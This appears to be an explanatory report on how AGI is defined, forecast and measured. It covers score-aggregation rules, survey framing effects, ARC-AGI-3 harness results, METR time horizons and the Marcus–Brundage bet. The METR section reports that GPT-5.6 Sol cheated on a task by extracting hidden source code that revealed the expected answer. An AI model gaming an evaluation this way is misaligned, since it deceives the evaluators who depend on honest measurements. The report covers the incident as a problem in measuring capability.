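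Even specialists change their minds about how much a system must do. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will be able to take over software engineering at an AI company. Kokotajlo had estimated that this would require a model to complete, with 80% success, tasks that take a human three years. After seeing how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 performed, he lowered the requirement to one year. His forecast changed partly because AI had improved and partly because he now thought a less capable model would be enough.

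Evaluators must also decide what resources to allow. The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the software around the model, and permission to search the web or keep notes can matter as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition also limits cost, requiring that the system cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. A system that could do everything at six times the cost of human labour would fail, and a modest price cut would make it AGI without changing its abilities. The limit is sensible for judging when companies will replace workers, but strange as a test of intelligence.

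It may also be unclear how many systems are under test. OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems", and Aguilera Briones notes that economic definitions can cover a collection of them. A company could put a program that drafts contracts and another that reads medical scans behind one chat window, which passes each request to the right program. Together, the two cover more paid work than either does alone. One evaluator might count this product as one broad system, and another might count two narrow ones. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only commercially available systems, which excludes any stronger model that a company keeps for its own use.

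Finally, some definitions concern what a system could do, while others concern what happens to work once people use it. Aguilera Briones points out that a system can meet either kind of definition without meeting the other. A cheap translation program can take work from translators without matching their skill, because many customers will accept a worse translation at a hundredth of the price. A system can also match people at a task that nobody is paid to do. Job losses are therefore imperfect evidence of general intelligence, although they are the right thing for a labour ministry to track.

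### Combining strong and weak results

Suppose the evaluators have agreed on all of this and have scores from 0 to 100 in ten domains. System A scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. System B scores 80 in all ten. To find out which is closer to AGI, they need to combine the scores, and the usual ways of doing so belong to one family, the generalised mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

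Here $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ are the domain scores, and the exponent $p$ controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When $p$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores. As $p$ falls further, the weakest domain gets more weight, until only the minimum score matters.

| Rule | System A (nine 100s, one 0) | System B (ten 80s) |
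|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p$ = 1) | 90 | 80 |
| $p$ = 0.5 | 81 | 80 |
| Geometric mean ($p$ → 0) | 0 | 80 |
| Harmonic mean ($p$ = −1) | 0 | 80 |
| Minimum ($p$ → −∞) | 0 | 80 |

The order flips when $p$ is about 0.47, and we can't tell from the test results which side of that point to choose. The arithmetic mean suits an office that can give the system only the jobs it does well and leave the rest to people. The minimum suits work in which every job needs every ability, because a system missing one ability would then fail at every job.

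*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by Fares Fourati, argues that general intelligence is more like the second case. Human abilities depend on one another (reasoning needs working memory, for example), and people with one extreme deficit usually struggle well beyond that domain. Fourati therefore rejects the simple average that Hendrycks and colleagues use. But the minimum tracks progress poorly, since it stays at zero until the worst domain improves. As a compromise, he calculates the generalised mean for every $p$ from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

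Applying the method to the domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published lowers GPT-5 from an average of 58% (one point above the total given earlier) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. Of the two invented systems, B would get about 80% and the other about 38%.

The measure is right to penalise a missing ability, but its exact numbers don't deserve much trust. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, and the formula doesn't work with a zero when $p$ is negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with one ten-thousandth of a percent. The result depends on that choice, and with a floor of 1% instead, GPT-5 would score about 36%. Fourati also shows that raising memory storage from 0% to 30% would add only three points to GPT-5's average but would more than double its coherence score, to roughly 54%. A developer who added a mediocre memory could therefore report a small or a large improvement,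 depending on which measure they chose.

Fourati offers as evidence for the measure that GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores of about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC puzzle benchmark, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on another hard reasoning test. This is weak support because the percentages come from unrelated scales, and the scores would not have been close if the puzzles had been harder or easier.

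### Is generality always relative?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) tries to prove that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time and computing power. Relative to those choices, an agent is AGI if it satisfies nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires it to perform well enough on all but a small share of tasks. The others require it to learn during a task, transfer what it has learned, combine skills, cope with small changes, pursue goals, benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success, and respect constraints.

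The first theorem uses an agent that does well on one task and badly on another. The agent passes a test that contains only the first task and fails a test that contains only the second. The theorem is correct and essentially repeats the example of text and images. It shows that a claim of AGI must come with a set of tasks, or at least a range of acceptable sets, but not that all sets are equally reasonable. The proof relies on single-task tests, which nobody would accept as tests of generality. A very capable system might pass every mixture of tasks that people seriously proposed.

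Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mixture of tasks can end an agent's AGI status, but his proof requires a larger change. Suppose the breadth axiom tolerates failure on 10% of tasks and the agent fails on 4%. At least another 6% of the mixture would have to shift to tasks the agent fails before it stopped qualifying. Only a system right at the limit is as fragile as Majumdar suggests, and any test with a pass mark has such borderline cases. Another of his theorems, which says that no system can be robust to all disturbances, has a similar flaw, because its last step works only if the tolerated failure rate is exactly zero.

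Majumdar concludes that no computable procedure can certify AGI, and therefore that an AI system cannot certify itself. He relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. At most, this rules out a perfect certifier for every possible program. People who evaluate AI want good evidence about one system, and statistics can provide it. An agent that failed on 10% of tasks would complete 50 randomly chosen tasks without a failure only about 0.5% of the time. It is also doubtful that the theorem applies to all the cases Majumdar has in mind, because it is about programs that may run forever, whereas his agents have limited time. If the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, an evaluator could in principle run the agent on all of them.

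The axioms require tools to improve an agent's average performance by at least a fixed amount. An agent that already scores almost perfectly without tools could not improve by that much, so a system that qualified as AGI could stop qualifying if its performance without tools rose to that level.

Majumdar's argument supports the rule that claims about AGI should specify the tasks and conditions they cover. He calls predictions of when AGI will arrive "category errors", but that objection applies only to predictions that omit these details.

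### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones, writing in June 2026, tests how much the choice of definition matters by applying several to a single claim: that current generative AI already counts as AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He first rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- whether competent evaluators could agree on the result of a test
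- whether the definition requires real breadth
- whether it states what role autonomy plays
- whether it specifies the standard of comparison
- whether the same rule will mean the same thing over time

A separate audit, which he does not score, covers who controls the definition.

| Type of definition | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
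| Better than humans at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unclear without evidence about jobs |
| Levels (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | Only "emerging" AGI |
| Psychological tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
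| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

A sixth position, that AGI has no useful shared definition, gives no verdict. The table's evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 solved 24% of the private puzzles, so it doesn't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

The definitions in the first and fourth rows can both use the well-educated adult as their standard, yet they give opposite answers. The first requires a system to beat that adult on many tasks, while the fourth requires it to match the adult across the whole range of mental abilities. The models of the time failed the fourth because they had almost no long-term memory storage. The claim that AI "beats educated adults" combines the demanding-sounding comparison from one definition with the lenient rule from the other, so it is unclear whether it means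 at some things or at everything.

A defender of the claim can reply that the stricter definitions require the wrong things. It may seem perverse to deny that a system is AGI just because it remembers things differently, if it can handle most of an educated adult's job. Aguilera Briones thinks this reply has force, but sees it as an argument for preferring one definition over another, which its supporters should make openly. That seems right, because further tests could show how bad the system's memory is but wouldn't settle whether AGI requires a good one.

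Aguilera Briones's ratings are less secure than his main point. He chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and he acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ratings. Some could easily differ. For example, he rates Hendrycks and colleagues' definition "high" for testability, although it has no fixed questions. The low marks in the first row are also little evidence about any real opponent, because he assembled that definition from common ways of arguing. These problems have little effect on the verdicts, which depend on what each definition requires, and readers can check that.

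### Vague or contested?

These disagreements might mean only that "AGI" is vague, like many useful words. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI with driving to the Bay Area. "The Bay Area" is precise enough for a driver leaving New York to choose a road. Near the end of the trip, the driver has to pick San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose, and passengers may disagree about whether an outlying town counts as part of the Bay Area. On this view, the term "AGI" worked well enough while AGI was decades away, and now people just need more specific words.

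This kind of vagueness is usually easy to handle. A map-maker can draw a boundary around the Bay Area for some purpose, and few people will think the map-maker has misunderstood what the Bay Area really is.

The philosopher W. B. Gallie described a more stubborn kind of disagreement, over what he called essentially contested concepts. These are terms from politics, art and morality, such as "democracy", that both describe a thing and praise it. Each side wants the term for itself, so more facts do not end the argument. Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" is much the same kind of term. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) likewise traces the lack of an agreed definition to conflicting values about which forms of intelligence and technology are worth building.

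The debate over AGI looks partly like this. ARC Prize maintains that an economic definition is an incorrect measure of intelligence, and Goldfeder and colleagues want to retire the idea of generality altogether. If the word were merely vague, Chollet and OpenAI could each use a different label and end the dispute. But AGI may not fit Gallie's account completely. One of his conditions is that the rivals all accept a common example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. The obvious candidate is the human mind, but Goldfeder and colleagues do not consider it general.

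More evidence can also settle more of the dispute than the comparison with democracy suggests. A system that learned every job faster than people do, and did it better and more cheaply without supervision, would satisfy almost every definition in the previous section. A few people might still object to how it had learned, as Bach does, but most of the dispute would be over. In Irving's terms, nobody standing in the middle of San Francisco wonders whether they have reached the Bay Area. The choice of definition matters most for systems that are excellent at some things and poor at others, as current systems are.

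*From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings* (2026) proposes a way to work with such concepts before anyone settles their definitions. Researchers would first identify an "essence", the features that everyone agrees are necessary, and then map the options on which they differ. For AGI, the essence might be little more than competence across many kinds of task, and the map would cover the choices described above. The essence alone would not be enough to determine whether Astra qualifies, but the map would let two people find the exact choice on which they disagree.

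There may also be good reasons to keep several definitions. Aguilera Briones distinguishes using a definition to settle whether AGI has arrived from using it to share a vocabulary, make forecasts or trigger safety measures. A safety trigger should go off early, even if that means some false alarms. A contract that transfers valuable rights when AGI arrives needs a test that is much harder to pass by mistake. A regulator and a court could therefore reach different verdicts on the same system while both using sensible definitions.

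### How wording moves a forecast

Surveys about when AGI will arrive get different answers depending on how they word the question. The largest of these surveys asked 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. Katja Grace and colleagues conducted it in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2025. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. The median answer for the "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later.

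The survey defined full automation as the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, and respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come very close, so the two dates should be nearly the same. Most of the 69-year gap between them seems to come from the wording rather than from any difference between the milestones. Perhaps "occupation" made people picture a nurse's or judge's whole job, with all the responsibility and human contact, while "task" made them picture something small enough to automate. Sarma and colleagues instead explain the gap by interpreting full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as ability, which conflicts with the instruction to ignore adoption.

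Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a more extreme case, a 2023 study that asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. They gave a median probability of 5% when asked for a percentage, but an answer about 750,000 times smaller when asked for odds of one in some number and shown examples of other unlikely events.

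The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI again in April and May 2026, using the strict definition based on 90th-percentile professionals. Experts gave a median date of 2050, and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, gave 2047. These dates are close to the earlier 2047, but the question was different. The institute asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists, so these are forecasts of when AGI will be recognized, which could be years after it is built.

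The 2050 date also assumes that such agreement comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held both median views would therefore put the chance of agreement by 2050 at only 40%. A footnote adds to the confusion by describing the standard as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile. The Forecasting Research Institute previously revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out an error in how it presented a similar question, about what the panel would later judge.

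Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group, roughly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The later dates may also reflect a habit of underestimating AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

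A forecast is easier to check when it names a specific event. Kokotajlo and colleagues predict an "automated coder", which they define as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for it was mid-2028. By contrast, the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone can grade that prediction, credits the report for grading its previous forecasts, of which it judged two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. But the new prediction doesn't define AGI, so Benaich will have to choose a definition before he can grade it.

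## How have general abilities been tested, and what did the tests find?

The oldest proposals for testing machine intelligence relied on conversation and paid work. Newer tests measure how well a system learns unfamiliar games, how long a task it can finish, and whether its office work is good enough to use. In 2026, the best systems' scores on the games rose from almost zero to almost 100%, but these systems still fell short on work that needs judgement.

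### Conversation and employment

Language models have done much better at the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, than earlier, simpler chatbots. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat with a person and a model side by side for five minutes and asked them to pick the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when they had not.

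A five-minute Turing test checks whether a model can sound like a person, which is a small part of what most definitions of AGI require. AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence in September 2026, but the only evidence it listed for the Turing test came from earlier GPT models.

In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested an "employment test" that a program would pass if it could do the jobs people do for pay. Researchers could measure progress by the share of jobs that machines did acceptably. OpenAI's charter later defined AGI in a similar way. Running the full test would mean trying a system in every occupation, so researchers use samples of work.

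### Learning games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the test that Brockman cited when he spoke of an AGI era, consists of 135 small, hand-designed, turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment, form a theory, and carry what they learn from one level to the next.

ARC Prize set its human baseline by testing roughly 500 people, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, and they attempted about nine games each. At least two people solved each game. ARC Prize therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person could solve them all.

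The score depends on whether a system finishes and how many actions it takes, because otherwise a program could do well by trying every possible move. The human baseline for each level includes only people who completed it.

In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 recordings of their games and reasoning to describe what went wrong. In one game, the player had to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth action, Opus had identified that one control rotated the container and another dipped it, but it never connected the two. The models also kept mistaking the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, and GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout.

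Opus sometimes succeeded for the wrong reason. It finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That level happened to be passable despite the mistake, but the second required pushing things into matching shapes, and Opus never recovered. Someone who had seen only the first level would have thought Opus understood the game.

Scores rose to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

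| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
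| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

### What the adapter changed

A model plays one of these games through a long series of separate requests. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward notes it had written to itself, but it lost the rest of its earlier reasoning. The adapter kept that reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize could not read. It also compressed long conversations so that Astra could keep using them. Astra no longer had to work out the same things repeatedly. On games it solved in both harnesses at the same setting, Astra processed about half as much text with the adapter, and the runs were 3.7 times faster.

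The standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions. The adapter shows how well Astra plays with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both, although it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The technology site TNW did too, and later explained the mistake in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in under two months.

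TNW's headline goes too far, though. The adapter let Astra keep its own thoughts, as the human players could, but gave it no hints about the games and no new tools. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would presumably play badly too. The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the adapter may be fairer for comparing Astra with people.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra averaged 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize found that once the best models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could solve the games.

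Other harnesses change more than memory. One called PRO-LONG let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its tools together, since the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built, compared with its official score of 30.2%. Some of the rise in scores during 2026 may therefore come from better harnesses rather than better models.

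By November, several models had almost perfect scores. These are some of the entries in ARC Prize's *Results*, along with scores on the older ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
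| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The list gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. GPT-6's 99.95% fits its adapter run, while GPT-5.6's 7.78% came from the standard harness, so the column mixes scores from different setups. GPT-6.2's perfect score probably also came from an adapter run.

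The leading models now score too close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 for it to separate them, but it still separates weaker models. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are two points apart on the static puzzles but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3's games. If the two models used similar harnesses, the games measure something that the puzzles do not.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, the organisation that tests AI agents, expresses ability in hours. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A curve of this kind can be written as

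$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a human expert needs and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls. At $t = h$ the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the model's "50% time horizon".

METR first put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8. The same curve gives a horizon of 9 minutes for 90% success and about half a minute for 99%, so the horizon depends heavily on the reliability an employer needs. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it accurately would require many more very short tasks.

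The hours in these figures measure how long tasks take people, though readers often mistake them for how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete, which is also slightly wrong because success varies among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

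Measuring the best models has become harder as they improve. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the old and new 50% horizons in minutes, with the range of uncertainty in brackets:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
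| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% under METR's new set of tasks, although the model had not changed. The new set had 31 tasks that METR thought would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

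In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer tasks and some that a computer can't mark. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is presumably at a 50% success rate, METR's usual measure. The length of task that the best models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

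The investor Ramez Naam extrapolated from METR's chart. His comparisons, as Faisal reports them, imply horizons at 80% success of roughly 5 hours for Google's models and 11 hours for OpenAI's. The last 80% figure above, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos in May, was just over 3 hours.

The speed of improvement is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, because an error that makes every horizon 40% too short doesn't change the rate of growth. Whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people remains untested. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

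Equal steps on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long tasks took people with the results of 26 AI systems, and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

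Cheating also causes errors in these tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted runs that involved cheating.

### Work that people actually need done

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a clear way to tell whether the agent succeeded. OSWorld 2.0 is closer to office work, since the model has to operate a computer to do tasks an office worker might have. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored lower on two other tests of agents, with 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

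A stricter test is to give a model work that an employer needs done and judge whether the result would be acceptable from an employee. Epoch AI, a research group, did this with its own work in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines results from many benchmarks.

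METR found something similar when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

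Naam tried to measure the gap between test tasks and real work using internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam estimated 80%-success horizons of about 9 minutes on Google's real tasks and 16 minutes on OpenAI's. The figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones.

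There are at least two plausible explanations for the gap. The models may lack context. METR compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do, whereas employees know the project, their colleagues and what their manager will dislike. If so, better access to company records might close much of the gap. Another possibility is that developers train models mostly on tasks that a computer can mark, such as coding and mathematics, because right answers there are easy to reward. In that case, models could keep improving on tests for years without becoming nearly as good at choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was right.

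Neither explanation is settled. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review of the evidence by a careers organisation, calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Some experiments study this gap directly by putting AI managers in charge of a real café and a shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

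One of the lowest results was for freelance work. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) referred to findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Those findings predate Astra, so the figure may have changed a lot.

### Why a high score is not enough

The first set of ARC puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, shows how a test can lack construct validity, meaning that it fails to measure what it is supposed to. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that scored 45% on these puzzles but could not hold a conversation or write code. It had only 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned, while large language models have many billions. A language model with the same score might reason well about many things, but no one could tell that from the score alone.

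Developers can also train a model on tasks like those in the test. ARC Prize does not publish the questions it uses for official scores, so a model cannot memorise the answers, but a developer can still generate thousands of similar puzzles for practice. The team that won ARC Prize's 2025 competition, with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, relied heavily on such artificial puzzles. Chollet and colleagues call the broader problem "knowledge overfitting", and think the AI systems of 2025 could reason well only in areas their training had covered.

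A custom harness could also improve results a great deal. One raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from 81 cents to $31. Such harnesses were built for particular kinds of problem, so the higher score is a poor guide to how the model would do on other kinds.

METR's measure has a similar weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most, many of them in cybersecurity and machine learning. AI companies already train models for that work because customers want it, so the results could overstate the models' ability at other things even if the companies aren't trying to improve their METR results.

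A company can also run a test several times and publish the best result, which Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call "benchmaxxing", according to TNW. OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches the adapter run with maximum reasoning. The published version gave a higher figure, close to the run with high reasoning. The difference hardly matters here, but on a test with noisier results, choosing among six settings could make a model look much better than it is. Vincent Sunn Chen, of the AI data company Snorkel AI, gives a more innocent explanation for changing scores. He says developers are often still adjusting the model and the harness just before a launch.

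Even an honest score on a valid test covers only part of what people mean by general ability. Epoch AI's index put Astra first overall in September, but Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that Astra set a record in mathematics while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 in software. On two tests of professional work that TNW describes, Astra scored about 80 points higher than Sol on one and about 80 points lower on the other.

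### Moved goalposts or better tests?

When AI systems pass a test, researchers usually make a harder one. ARC Prize followed ARC-AGI-1 with ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and the games in 2026, and it is already considering what should come next. Some people see this as moving the goalposts, since a machine can never qualify as AGI if its critics reject every test it passes.

This complaint has some merit because ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so a new test will make AI look weak almost by design. If we tested people only on tasks that are easy for computers, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers, we would conclude that people were not very intelligent. ARC Prize also defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns, and Astra learned the games more efficiently than the typical person who solved them.

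The other view is that passing a test can reveal a flaw in the test. Before the tiny network scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, people could reasonably think that solving so many of the puzzles required broad intelligence. Once we learn that a system without general ability can do well on a test, it makes little sense to keep using that test as evidence of general ability.

ARC Prize also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI, so it is hard to accuse the foundation of changing its mind because Astra did well. The accusation is fairer against anyone who called a test decisive and dropped it once a machine passed. It does not apply to METR's changes, because METR's measure has no pass mark and adding longer tasks only lets it keep measuring.

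The next ARC test may be harder to defend. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI. Very few people could improve an AI system or make an important discovery, so failing such a test would not show that a system was less capable than an ordinary person, though the test could still be useful. ARC Prize's earlier tests compared AI with members of the public, and changing that comparison really would move the goalposts for "human-level" AI.

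### Criteria fixed in advance

One way to avoid this argument is to agree on the criteria before anyone knows the result. In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
2. read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
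3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

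Marcus and Brundage consider the first four tasks within reach of ordinary adults, the next two within reach of experts, and the last four challenging even for the most proficient people. A system that did all of the first six would still have to do two of the hardest four to pass, which almost no human could do. Passing would be strong evidence of general ability, as both men agree, but failing would not show that a system was less general than a person.

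Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if he loses the bet, while Marcus gives $2,000 if he does. Purely as a wager, Brundage's side is worth taking only if AI has more than a 91% chance of succeeding. The forecasting site Metaculus put Brundage's chance of winning at 17% in January 2025, in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

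The bet is still open, and those forecasts are now too old to be much use. Astra's results are relevant to at least two of the tasks. It learned unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, although those are much simpler than most video games. OpenAI also used it to put the proposed Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check, but the bet's proof task is much broader and requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

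A panel of judges will decide the result, and the written criteria leave them to determine what counts as "Pulitzer-caliber" and whether a system is too specialised to qualify. AI can't use a completely separate system for each of the ten tasks, but some tailoring is allowed. The judges can also credit AI with a task that nobody has tried if they think it would be feasible for about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work. This stops a task from failing merely because it has no commercial value, but it means the judges may have to assess a system that doesn't exist.

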